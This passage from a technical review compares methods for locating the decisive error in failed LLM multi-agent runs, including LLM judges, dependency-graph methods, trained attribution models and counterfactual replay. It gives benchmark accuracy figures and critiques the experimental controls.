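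Longer logs are harder for both procedures, but the number of steps after the error may not be the main reason. Zhang, Feng and colleagues compared runs within each set of tasks and found no consistent relation between accuracy and the distance from the error to the end of the run. On two of the sets, accuracy fell more consistently as the amount of text grew. On VitaBench, which covers everyday services, all-at-once found 38.9% of the labelled steps in the third of the logs with the least text and 11.1% in the third with the most. The corresponding figures on TravelPlanner were 10.1% and 1.3%. Harder tasks may also produce longer logs, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of length.

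Xu and Gao changed the text while keeping the error the same. In the text-game runs, the agent's reasoning ends at the injected error. Adding a generic sentence to each later step lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points. Adding reasoning about the task lowered it by 4.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 9.0 for Claude Sonnet 5. Extra text after the error therefore lowers accuracy much less than removing the reasoning that contains the error does. These runs have only 30 steps, so the effect could be larger in longer ones.

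Many wrong answers are also close to the right step. On the hand-crafted Who&When logs, GPT-4o with the all-at-once method named the exact step 4.4% of the time, but came within one step 12.1% of the time and within five steps 43.1% of the time. That last range covers 11 steps, so each received about 4% of the answers on average. The judge often found the right part of the log but was hardly more likely to name the labelled step than a nearby one, perhaps because it lost count of the steps.

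The step-by-step method doesn't require the model to count, and its answers were more precise. They matched the exact step 7.9% of the time and were within five steps of it 33.6% of the time.

Losing count could also explain part of the gap between agent-level and step-level accuracy. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues ran all-at-once with GPT-4o on the hand-crafted logs, GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8% of cases but the right step in only 6.9%. They conclude that judges often blame the right agent for the wrong reason, but a judge that understood the error and gave the wrong step number would produce the same result. Comparing the judge's written explanations with the annotators' would help distinguish these cases.

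### The model and the reference answer

A judge's accuracy depends partly on the model used. On TraceElephant, Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did better than the smaller Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. On 200 runs from *LongRCA Bench*, GPT-5.6 Sol found 17.0% of the labelled steps using the all-at-once method, while a Qwen3.5 model with 35 billion parameters found only 3.5%. However, Rahman and colleagues found no advantage for larger models among their six frontier judges.

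Some judges change their answer when they are given the same run again. Shen and colleagues gave each judge the same 20 runs three times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same answer all three times for 19 of the runs and GPT-6.1 Sol for 15, but GPT-5.5 did so for only 6 and o3 for 5. Taking the most common of several answers might help with the older models, but it would do little for GPT-6 Astra, which usually repeats its mistakes.

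The newer models also mark mistakes more often. Shen and colleagues included ten successful runs without telling the judges, and the two GPT-6 models each marked a mistake in eight of them. GPT-5.5 did so in four runs and o3 in three. A successful run can contain a real mistake that the agent later corrected, but this tendency may help explain why the newer models so often choose a step that is too early.

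Withholding the reference answer lowers accuracy for every procedure on TraceElephant.

| Judge | Step-level accuracy, with answer | Step-level accuracy, without answer |
|---|---|---|
| All-at-once | 28.1% | 22.7% |
| Step-by-step | 16.7% | 12.5% |
| Binary search | 12.9% | 9.1% |
| Agentic | 30.3% | 26.1% |

The losses range from 3.8 to 5.4 points. The agentic judge loses about three times as many points without the inputs and metadata as it does without the reference answer. This is useful for developers, who can usually record what their own agents receive even when they have no reference answer.

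## Judges given dependency graphs or trained for attribution

In the supermarket run, a judge that traced the empty page back to its source would find the overly narrow query. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 have a language model do this tracing systematically, usually after it has built a graph of which steps supplied information to which. Others train a model on failed runs whose decisive error is already known.

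### Did the step receive valid inputs?

CHIEF, the method introduced in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, has an LLM divide the log into subtasks, such as finding the shops and checking their prices. CHIEF gives it two worked examples from a library of human solutions to other GAIA and AssistantBench tasks. The LLM then summarizes what each agent observed, thought, did and produced, and links the subtasks, agents and steps. A link between two steps records a piece of data that one produced and the other used. A link between two agents or subtasks describes how an error in the first would show up in the second.

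Next, the LLM writes a checklist for each subtask, covering its goal, its preconditions, the evidence to check and the conditions for success. These checklists, which the paper calls "virtual oracles", reflect only the LLM's view of what should have happened. The LLM then works backwards from the last subtask, looking first for subtasks that fail their checklists, then for suspicious agents within them, and then for suspicious steps.

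The final stage chooses among these steps. A step that received valid inputs but produced a wrong output is a strong candidate. If an earlier error explains the wrong output, CHIEF traces the data back to the first step that produced a wrong output from valid inputs. It gives little weight to errors that the agents later corrected.

Loops need a separate rule, because a failure in one round carries over to the next. CHIEF checks whether the planner changed its approach. In one run, WebSurfer learned that version 1 of a product was obsolete and found a link to version 2, but the planner kept asking about version 1, so the planner is responsible. In another, the planner kept repeating that the shop must offer self-service printing, but WebSurfer kept ignoring this, so WebSurfer is responsible.

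In the supermarket run, step 2 received a sound plan and produced a bad query. Step 3 inherited that query and step 4 inherited the empty page, so CHIEF should name step 2. However, the final prompt also includes a tie-break that favours the step that "first makes it hard or impossible to restore the correct reasoning path" over the earliest deviation. Read literally, the tie-break points to step 4, because the searcher could still have widened the query there, whereas the definition of the decisive error points to step 2.

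CHIEF uses an LLM to write the graph, the checklists and the answers about what would have happened, all from the same log and without re-running any part of the task. If the LLM invents a link in the graph, the mistake can carry through to the diagnosis, as the paper acknowledges.

The paper reports that CHIEF uses 55,085 tokens per hand-crafted log, about 2.6 times as many as a single judgement of the whole log. This count seems too low, because each of the seven prompts in the appendix includes the whole log. Perhaps it leaves out some of the stages that build the graph.

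### Tracing the supermarket failure

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents EMFA, a method that starts from the end of the log. It would handle the supermarket run roughly as follows.

1. The LLM describes what a successful answer would look like, using only the user's question. It then searches the last five steps for the one that gives the final answer. Here that is step 5, which states that no supermarket qualifies.
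2. It divides the log into subtasks and records who supplied what. Step 5 relied on the report at step 4, which relied on the empty page at step 3, which came from the query at step 2, which followed the plan at step 1.
3. It reads these steps in order and marks where an error enters, where an agent merely passes it on and where an agent corrects it. The query is the source, step 3 is a carrier and step 5 is the symptom. Step 4 is also a carrier, unless the LLM decides that failing to try a wider query was a new error.
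4. It looks separately for loops and finds none. If the searcher had sent the same query three times, EMFA would look for the first step that started the repetition or kept it going.
5. It selects at most two candidates from the chain and two from the loops. Suppose it selects steps 2 and 4. For each, the LLM considers whether a small repair would have prevented the failure. Both repairs seem to work, so EMFA chooses step 2, where the error entered.

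EMFA can go wrong at the start, where the LLM has to decide from the question alone whether the answer is suspicious. It doesn't see the reference answer, and "no supermarket qualifies" could be true. The last stage also depends on a prediction that a wider query would have found some shops. The prediction is probably right, but only a real replay could test it.

Liao and colleagues point out that the Who&When annotators relied on expert judgement too. EMFA's approach is therefore a reasonable way to predict the annotators' labels, but matching those labels doesn't show that the proposed repair would have worked.

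Two related methods narrow the search in other ways. ECHO, from *Where Did It All Go Wrong?* (2025), gives summaries of the log to a panel of LLM analysts with different instructions. A "conservative" analyst needs strong evidence and prefers to blame one agent, while a "liberal" one accepts weaker evidence and considers errors shared by several agents. The panel then votes. *FALAT* (2026) uses the type of task to decide where to look first and removes candidate causes by following dependencies between steps. It then checks the remaining candidates and searches again around the most promising one.

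### What the structure adds

These are the published results without the reference answer, as Liao and colleagues list them.

| Method | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHO | 67.2% | 27.2% | 67.9% | 26.8% |
| FALAT | 59.7% | 38.0% | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| CHIEF | 68.8% | 45.6% | 72.4% | 29.3% |
| EMFA | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

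EMFA leads CHIEF by 3.45 points at the step level on the hand-crafted logs, with 19 correct answers out of 58 against CHIEF's 17. On the algorithm-generated logs it leads by 4.4 points, or about six more correct answers out of 126. Neither lead is large enough to show that EMFA is better, especially since the two methods used different models. When CHIEF is given the reference answer, its step-level accuracy rises to 52.0% on the algorithm-generated logs and stays at 29.3% on the hand-crafted ones.

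Both papers also tried other models. CHIEF had the reference answer in these tests and EMFA did not.

| Method | Model | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIEF | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.0% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.6% | 27.6% |
| CHIEF | Gemini 3 Flash | 50.8% | 29.3% |
| CHIEF | GPT-5.2 | 43.7% | 24.1% |
| CHIEF | Kimi K2 | 42.1% | 24.1% |
| CHIEF | Qwen3-235B | 32.5% | 22.4% |
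| EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| EMFA | GLM-4.7 | 40.5% | 25.9% |
| EMFA | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 40.5% | 24.6% |
| EMFA | Qwen3.5-397B | 39.7% | 29.3% |

EMFA does best with GPT-4o, by far the oldest of its four models. Its lead over CHIEF disappears with any of the others. Perhaps Liao and colleagues fitted the prompts and rules to GPT-4o's mistakes on these logs. If so, a developer using a newer model should expect the lower figures.

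*ReCast* tested an ordinary judge using the same model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. Reading step by step, the judge found 29.8% of the labelled steps in the short logs and 21.3% in the long ones. EMFA's structure therefore seems to add about 11 points on the short logs and three on the long ones, though this is a rough estimate because the two papers' set-ups differ. A stronger model can help as much. The best newer judges in the October 2026 comparison reached 52.4% and 39.3% without a graph, although on only about half of the benchmark.

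The papers also tested partial versions of each method.

| Version | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-log judge | 61.1% | 13.5% | 50.0% | 5.2% |
| CHIEF, graph only | 66.7% | 24.6% | 37.9% | 19.0% |
| CHIEF, graph and checklists | 61.1% | 34.1% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| CHIEF, graph and final stage | 65.1% | 27.0% | 50.0% | 22.4% |
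| CHIEF, complete | 76.8% | 52.0% | 77.6% | 29.3% |
| EMFA, LLM picks candidates directly | 42.1% | 29.4% | 53.5% | 19.0% |
| EMFA, loops only | 21.4% | 13.5% | 27.6% | 1.7% |
| EMFA, error chain only | 44.4% | 33.3% | 55.2% | 31.0% |
| EMFA, complete | 66.7% | 50.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |

On the hand-crafted logs, CHIEF with only its graph found eight more of the faulty steps than the whole-log judge but seven fewer of the responsible agents. The paper suggests that a dense graph overloads the model unless something guides the model through it. Every partial version of CHIEF includes the graph, so we can't tell from this test whether the checklists and final questions would work as well without it.

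With loop analysis added to its error chain, EMFA finds 21 more steps in the short logs but only one more in the long Magentic-One logs, where one would expect loops. Part of the reason may be that the complete method considers up to four candidates and each partial method only two, and four candidates cover nearly half of a log of eight or nine steps. On the short logs, the two parts separately find 17 and 42 steps, at most 59 between them, but the complete method finds 63. In at least four logs, then, the final check picked the right step from the longer list although neither partial method had found it. Random variation between runs could explain this.

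A control experiment in *Scope Delineation Before Localization*, by Sun, Li and colleagues, suggests another reason for caution. Their method, SDBL, marks a few suspicious steps, then shows the judge the whole log with this list. They tried three ways of making the list with GPT-4o: asking about each step in turn, applying simple rules about loops and agents exceeding their authority, and choosing steps at random.

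| Steps flagged for the judge | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (all-at-once) | 51.1% | 13.5% | 53.4% | 3.5% |
| Random | 56.4% | 31.8% | 63.0% | 14.8% |
| Judged step by step | 64.3% | 32.5% | 61.1% | 25.9% |
| Chosen by rules | 68.3% | 33.3% | 63.0% | 27.8% |

Random hints more than doubled step-level accuracy on the short logs, where their score was within two logs of the best list's. The reason is unclear, but the list pairs agents' names with step numbers, which might help a judge that loses count. The choice of hints mattered much more on the long logs. Because even random hints can raise accuracy, a fair test of a graph would compare it with a meaningless list or graph in the same format, as well as with a plain judge. Neither the CHIEF nor the EMFA ablation includes such a control.

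### Checking a suspicion with tools

*Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes ErrorProbe, which lets the judge gather new evidence. ErrorProbe first tags steps that match one of 14 published failure types, such as an agent ignoring another agent's message. It then traces the dependencies backwards from the symptom and drops the branches that didn't contribute to it.

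Three LLM agents examine what is left. The Strategist proposes explanations for the failure. The Investigator has to support each one with evidence, for example by rerunning code or checking whether a value meets a constraint set at an earlier step. The Arbiter discards explanations with weak or missing evidence and names the agent and step responsible for the failure. Rerunning suspicious code can confirm that it crashes, but it doesn't show that fixing it would have made the whole run succeed.

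ErrorProbe can also keep a memory of errors it has confirmed with tools. In one coding run, an agent claimed to have written a sorting program, but the file was cut off partway. ErrorProbe named no agent without the memory, but when it had the memory, a stored reminder to check that file operations had succeeded led it to the right agent and step.

The table gives step-level accuracy. TracerTraj is the training collection described in the next part, and ErrorProbe's test uses its coding runs.

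| Model | Method | TracerTraj, coding | Algorithm-generated | Hand-crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Single judge | 8.7% | 41.3% | 13.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ErrorProbe | 34.6% | 58.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | ErrorProbe with memory | 39.4% | 59.5% | 29.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Single judge | 7.9% | 18.5% | 19.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | ErrorProbe | 20.5% | 29.4% | 27.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | ErrorProbe with memory | 29.6% | 34.1% | 29.6% |

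Here the judge and ErrorProbe run on the same model, and ErrorProbe scores higher in all six comparisons. This is better evidence for a method than a comparison across different models. Liao and colleagues leave ErrorProbe out of their comparison, although its 59.5% on the algorithm-generated logs is well above EMFA's 50.0%. Accuracy still depends heavily on the model. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues, for example, report lower scores for ErrorProbe with a small Qwen model.

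With Claude and no memory, ErrorProbe identifies the right step in 58.7% of the algorithm-generated logs but the right agent in only 49.2%, even though the log shows which agent acted at each step. So in at least 9.5% of the logs, ErrorProbe either named an agent that didn't act at the step it chose or wrote the agent's name in a form that the scoring didn't accept. Looking up the agent in the log from the chosen step would fix this.

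With Claude, the memory helps find only one more labelled step on each Who&When subset. Li and colleagues also report that memories from KodCode, a set of programming tasks, improve attribution on TracerTraj. They treat this as transfer to a new domain, but some of TracerTraj's coding runs come from KodCode, so the domains are quite similar. They acknowledge that ErrorProbe has trouble with silent failures, where an agent's output is technically valid but wrong and nothing looks abnormal.

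### Training a model on known errors

A general-purpose model may never have been trained to find decisive errors, so *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one to do this. Because human labels are too scarce for this training, the paper automatically produces TracerTraj, a collection of more than 2,000 labelled runs from six agent frameworks and six sets of tasks in coding, mathematics and general research.

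Some of the labels come from errors injected into successful runs at randomly chosen steps, much as in *Who&When Pro*.

The other labels come from real failures. An LLM that knows the correct answer proposes a small correction to the first step, and the system continues from there. If it still fails, the LLM corrects the second step of the original run instead, and so on. The first step whose correction leads to success becomes the label. The researchers actually carry out these reruns, unlike the imagined ones in CHIEF and EMFA, but only to create the training data.

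The second procedure tends to place the label too early. Suppose a rerun has a 20% chance of succeeding regardless of the correction. If five correct steps come before the error and each gets one try, the chance that one of them wrongly gets the label is $1-0.8^5$, or 67%. The procedure also doesn't require the original step to have been a mistake, so in the supermarket run the label could go to the planner for not dictating a better query.

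The trained model, AgenTracer-8B, starts from Qwen3-8B. It learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it makes several guesses about each log and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. A guess in the required format earns

$$R=\tfrac12\exp\!\left(-\frac{(\hat t-t^*)^2}{2}\right)+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{I}[\hat a=a^*],$$

where $\hat t$ and $\hat a$ are the guessed step and agent and $t^*$ and $a^*$ are the labels. A guess in the wrong format earns nothing. In the supermarket run, naming the query writer at step 2 earns 1. Naming the searcher at step 3 earns about 0.30, and naming it at step 4 earns 0.07. The partial credit gives the model something to learn from even when all its guesses are wrong. In a long log, though, it can earn half the reward by naming the right agent at a completely wrong step.

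The results on Who&When without the reference answer are as follows.

| Model | Algorithm-generated: agent | Algorithm-generated: step | Hand-crafted: agent | Hand-crafted: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 60.3% | 5.6% | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.1% | 25.9% | 51.7% | 6.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.1% | 38.8% | 50.0% | 19.0% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 63.7% | 37.3% | 63.8% | 20.7% |

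Training greatly improved the small model. The abstract reports a lead of up to 18.18 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The closest match in the full results is a 17.4-point lead over Gemini in naming the agent in hand-crafted logs when both models have the reference answer. When the models must name the step without the reference answer, AgenTracer-8B finds one more step than Claude in the hand-crafted logs and about two fewer in the algorithm-generated ones. An 8-billion-parameter model that matches Claude Sonnet 4 is still useful because it is much cheaper to run. But the models it was compared with all date from 2025, and the newer judges described earlier do considerably better.

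Zhang and colleagues also gave three agent systems AgenTracer's written diagnoses before the systems retried their tasks. Performance rose by 4.8 to 14.2 points. The feedback may have helped even when it named the wrong step, so this experiment doesn't measure attribution accuracy.

### From injected errors to natural ones

Training on injected errors makes sense only if the model learns something that also applies to natural failures. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful test because the ASCon model was trained on an extended TracerTraj and then applied to Who&When without further training.

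ASCon is a small neural network that runs on a consumer graphics card. An existing text model turns each step into a vector, which the network combines with information from neighbouring steps. It treats earlier and later neighbours separately, since earlier steps help show whether an action was reasonable and later ones show its effects. It also builds a vector for each agent from that agent's steps and uses it to reassess those steps. It then picks the highest-scoring agent and the highest-scoring step independently.

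The table gives step-level accuracy over all the test logs in each collection.

| Method | Trained for attribution? | TracerTraj | Who&When |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCon | Yes | 63.3% | 20.1% |
| StepFinder | Yes | 52.7% | 19.0% |
| Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | Yes | 31.5% | 27.2% |
| AgenTracer | Yes | 22.4% | 26.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 32.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | No | 23.3% | 22.8% |

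The two small networks lose about two thirds of their accuracy when tested on Who&When, while the fine-tuned language models lose little or nothing. The small networks have probably learned patterns specific to TracerTraj. Its coding runs are especially suspect, because ASCon finds the labelled step in 52.8% of them, compared with 11.8% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the ErrorProbe tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet also did far worse on these runs than on Who&When. If a small network can predict labels that strong models can't find by reading the runs, the labels may follow a pattern that has little to do with visible mistakes.

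The drop may have causes other than artificial errors. Who&When uses different agent systems and tasks from TracerTraj, and its labels come from humans. Some of TracerTraj's labels also come from corrected replays instead of injected errors. Separating these causes would require scoring injected and natural failures from the same system.

AgenTracer also does worse in this test than in its original paper. Based on the averages that Jiang and colleagues report, it identifies the correct step in 44 of the 126 algorithm-generated logs, close to the original result, but in only five of the 58 hand-crafted logs, compared with 12 originally. Its accuracy at identifying the responsible agent in the hand-crafted logs falls from 63.8% to 27.6%. The CHIEF paper notes that AgenTracer's trained model isn't public, so Jiang and colleagues may have had to rebuild it, which may explain part of the difference.

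ASCon is more useful for giving hints to a judge than on its own. When DeepSeek V4 Pro received ASCon's scores along with the log, its step-level accuracy on Who&When rose from 22.3% to 43.5%. On the hand-crafted logs, the averages imply that it went from finding two correct steps to finding 19, the same number as EMFA, although ASCon alone finds only seven. ASCon's top few steps may often include the right one, and the judge can then choose among them. But random hints also helped GPT-4o in SDBL, and Jiang and colleagues report no test with random hints.

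ASCon normally just links each step to the next. Replacing these links with dependencies inferred by DeepSeek V4 Pro raised agent-level accuracy on coding tasks by about three points, but lowered step-level accuracy on coding and mathematics by about six. LLM-written links may be too noisy or too numerous to pinpoint a step. The test used a small trained network, so such links might still help a judge that can read them critically.

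DUOTRACE, the cascade-attribution model from August 2026, learns only from successful runs, so it doesn't need injected errors. Zhang and colleagues also included the kind of control missing from the ASCon test. They compared DUOTRACE with filters that kept the same number of steps, chosen at random, by matching words such as "error", or from the beginning of the log. DUOTRACE did better than all three with every judge they tried.

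DUOTRACE also improved accuracy on datasets whose format it hadn't seen in training. Adding it to the CORRECT judge raised step-level accuracy from 21.4% to 30.1% on AgentErrorBench and from 9.4% to 22.9% on the real-world runs in *LongRCA Bench*.

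## Testing a suspected step by changing it and re-running

A judge's verdict that the query caused the failure in the supermarket run implies that the run would have succeeded with a broader query. To test this with a replay, the developer restores the system to its state just before step 2, substitutes a broader query, lets the agents continue on their own and checks the new answer.

The definition of the decisive error treats the result of such a test as fixed, so that the corrected run either succeeds or fails. But LLM agents behave differently each time, so in practice a correction changes the probability of success. If $a_t$ is the original action at step $t$ and $a'_t$ the corrected one, the effect of the correction is

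$$E_t=P(\text{success}\mid a'_t)-P(\text{success}\mid a_t).$$

To estimate the second term, the developer restores the same state, repeats the original action and lets the agents continue. If eight of ten replays succeed with the broader query and one of ten succeeds with the original, the estimated effect is 70 percentage points. Without the second set of replays, the developer couldn't tell how many of the eight would have succeeded anyway.

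### Restoring the state

An ordinary log doesn't contain enough information to re-run a task from a changed step. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) couldn't replay the published Who&When runs because the logs contain only the agents' messages. They had to run the tasks again and save the system's state at every step, including the agents' message histories and the browser's history.

*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, which records every request a system makes to a language model or tool, along with the reply. To return to a given step, SymTrace restarts the whole system but supplies the recorded replies instead of calling the model or tool. If a request differs from the recorded one, the replay stops. Once the replay reaches the chosen step, the system goes back to making live calls.

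Replaying a recorded reply shows an agent what it saw before, but doesn't restore the effects of its action. If an early step created an order in a shop's database, replaying the message "order created" doesn't put the order back. The developer has to reset the database and repeat the action, or restore a saved copy. Some actions, such as emailing a real customer, can't be undone, so *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) leaves tools with real side effects out of scope and uses simulated ones.

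Websites can also respond differently during a replay. In one of Luan and colleagues' runs, Wikipedia answered a request normally the first time but rejected it during the replay. Saved copies of web pages only partly solve this, because a corrected query may lead to pages the original run never visited.

Coding tasks are easier to re-run, since a developer can repeat the recorded commands in a fresh copy of the software environment. Even so, Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that changed each time.

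Simulated environments can contain hidden state too. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of apps. Using the original settings as far as they could reconstruct them, they reproduced the same printed outputs, database changes and test results in 42 runs. Also resetting the random-number generator before each interaction raised this to 68. Most of the gap came from differences in printed text. When only database changes and test results were compared, 66 runs matched without the reset and 70 with it.

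Even a replay that passes all these checks can differ in a way that matters later. After both methods passed every check for one run, Liu and Lu had each reconstructed system log out of an app and try to edit a playlist with the first login token. In one system, every login had produced the same token, so logging out disabled it and the edit failed. In the other, each login had its own token, so the edit worked.

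Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar gap using a scripted agent and tools that failed at random. They restored each of 24 saved states five times with the same random seed. The five copies always matched each other, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state left out the system's position in its random number sequence, and saving that position removed every difference.

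Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to compare an unedited replay with the original run and report how often the two match. They find that DoVer, *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and several other replay studies don't report this. Imperfect restoration may not always affect the conclusion, since the final grade stayed the same in all 24 of their states. Comparing corrected and uncorrected replays is still fair if both start from the same restored state, but the result may not apply to the run that originally failed.

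### Why one success proves little

Luan and colleagues took 54 successful multi-agent runs and repeated each one three times under the same settings. Of the 162 new runs, 85 failed. They also repeated 536 failed runs up to three times each, with no correction, and 6.9% of them succeeded at least once.

One of those successes came from a task about how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The agents still couldn't get the weather data, but this time they estimated 30% from general historical patterns. That happened to be the accepted answer, so the run passed even though the original problem remained.

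Now suppose that 15.4% of unaltered re-runs succeed, which is the baseline in a repair experiment described below. A developer makes an irrelevant change, runs the system three times and accepts the diagnosis if at least one run succeeds. The chance of accepting it is

$$1-(1-0.154)^3\approx 0.39.$$

The table shows how often an irrelevant change would pass this test and a stricter one.

| Success rate without a correction | Passes "at least 1 of 3" | Passes "at least 2 of 3" |
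|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 1% |
| 15.4% | 39% | 6% |
| 27.7% | 62% | 19% |
| 50% | 88% | 50% |

In Canale and Soulis's benchmark, agents succeeded 27.7% of the time when they repeated their original action at a randomly chosen step. Testing several suspected steps makes false alarms more likely. With a baseline of 15.4% and three irrelevant changes, each tried three times, at least one change would pass the looser test 78% of the time.

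The stricter test also rules out fewer irrelevant changes than the table suggests if some failed runs are more likely than others to succeed when re-run. In the extreme case, 15.4% of failed runs would always succeed on a second try and the rest never would. An irrelevant change would then pass either test 15.4% of the time. Replaying the runs without the correction would reveal this, because the same 15.4% would still succeed.

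### Where the comparison should start

The chance of recovering without a correction depends on where the replay starts. In one of Canale and Soulis's runs, an agent had to pay refunds for late deliveries and email the customer, but the email was missing or incomplete. When the agent repeated its original action, it succeeded in none of five replays from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. Re-running the whole task would therefore be a poor control for a correction at step 42.

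Replacing the email at step 43 led to success in all five replays, compared with one of five with the original email. If the replacement had no effect, a gap this large in its favour would occur by chance about 2% of the time. Another model proposed changing a refund at step 42. None of the five replays with that change succeeded, compared with three of five without it. Checking only whether the system ever recovers would miss the possibility that a correction makes failure more likely.

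Shah's method has the agent choose its action again at the suspected step and then lets the run continue. This can make a harmless early step look important, because the agents also choose every later action again. In the supermarket run, even if the agent repeats its sound plan at step 1, the query writer gets another chance to write a good query at step 2.

Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still has a clear effect. This works well if an agent decides to issue an improper refund and then carries out the decision. In the supermarket run, however, this rule could select step 4 instead of the decisive step 2. A more direct way to avoid the problem is to repeat the original action as a control. Later steps then vary in both sets of replays, so replacing the plan with an equally sound one should show an effect of about zero.

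### DoVer

DoVer was an early attempt to turn this kind of test into an automatic debugging tool for multi-agent systems. It works in four stages:

1. An LLM divides the failed run into attempts, starting a new one each time the team makes a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected step and explains what went wrong.
3. It writes a correction, which can change either the lead agent's plan or its instruction to another agent.
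4. DoVer restores the saved state at that step, applies the correction and runs the system to the end three times.

A diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three runs succeed. It is refuted if the agents carry out the correction in at least two runs but make little progress, and partially validated if they make some progress. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive because the agents didn't follow the corrected instruction.

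The first two rows below use the tasks from the hand-crafted Who&When logs. GSMPlus is a set of maths problems, which a different multi-agent system tried to solve.

| Tasks | Corrections tested | Successful runs | Validated | Partially validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
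| GAIA, easiest level | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

Ma, Zhang and colleagues report no replays without the correction, so we can't tell how much of this success DoVer caused. The 17.6% success rate on the Who&When tasks is close to the 15.4% baseline from the repair experiment, although the two studies used different runs. If every correction had the same 17.6% chance of success, about 8% would succeed at least twice in three runs, but 15% to 16% did. Either some corrections worked much better than others or some failed runs were easy to fix.

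The DoVer paper compares DoVer with two methods that criticise the final answer and then revise it. Neither method rescued any of the 26 failed GAIA runs from Who&When. But both act only after the original run has ended, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if the system restarted from the suspected step without a correction.

"Refuted" is also a strong word for what the test shows. In one run, DoVer's diagnosis was that WebSurfer had failed to find a file, but WebSurfer had already opened it. The correction told WebSurfer to open the file again, which it did, and the run still failed. The diagnosis was wrong in this case, but a run can also still fail after a correct diagnosis if the correction is badly written or the run has a second, independent error.

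Inconclusive cases can still be useful. One correction was an instruction for WebSurfer to jump to the bottom of an article, but WebSurfer had no tool for this and scrolled down only one page. After Ma, Zhang and colleagues added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDFs, DoVer solved three tasks that had been inconclusive.

### Checking only the next few steps

*Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) describes a method for improving what information agents keep in their context. The method replays only the decision in question. According to the paper, re-running the whole task is expensive, and the results are hard to interpret because later steps may diverge for unrelated reasons.

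*Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses a similar compromise for TraceElephant. Its agentic judge first proposes up to three suspected steps and describes what each should have produced. The method then replays the run up to a suspected step, changes the input to steer the agent away from the error, and checks whether the next three steps go as expected, without ever running the task to the end.

| Judge | Agent, with reference answer | Step, with reference answer | Agent, without reference answer | Step, without reference answer |
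|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic, log only | 65.9% | 30.3% | 59.1% | 26.1% |
| Agentic, with replay | 66.7% | 33.3% | 60.6% | 27.6% |

With the reference answer, replay raises step-level accuracy by three points and agent-level accuracy by 0.8 points. The per-system figures imply that it finds two more labelled steps in each of the three systems, or six more in 220 runs. This gain is too small to show that replay reliably helps.

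Replay can't find the labelled step if it isn't among the judge's suspects. Three steps may also be too few to distinguish a cause from a later chance to recover, such as step 4 of the supermarket run. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* acknowledges that the method tests only "local responsibility" and doesn't prove that a correction would rescue the run. The method also has no control that replays the step without changing its input.

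### Repairs as evidence

Ma and colleagues (the causal-graph group, not the DoVer group) tested whether their diagnoses lead to successful repairs. They selected 50 failed runs from Who&When. GPT-4o used each diagnosis to write a repair, for example changing "search for Oscar-winning films" to "search for 2023 Oscar-winning films". The system then continued from the repaired step.

| Type of failure | No repair | Random repair | Guided repair |
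|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 12.5% | 15.2% | 35.4% |
| Tool | 18.2% | 21.3% | 40.2% |
| Overall | 15.4% | 18.3% | 37.8% |

The original runs all failed, so the 15.4% presumably comes from running them again without a repair. The paper calls it the original, uncorrected success rate and doesn't say where these re-runs started. It also doesn't give the number of re-runs, but the overall percentages don't match whole numbers out of 50, so they are probably averages over several attempts.

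Random repair is a useful control because it shows that an arbitrary change helps very little. Guided repair does 19.5 points better, which is good evidence that the diagnosis and repair are useful together. But the two repairs differ in both where they change the run and how helpful the change is. GPT-4o might have written a clear instruction that would have helped at several steps. A better control would be to have GPT-4o write an equally careful repair for another plausible step.

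Even a repair that reliably works may come after the original mistake. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, and correcting either step could make the run succeed.

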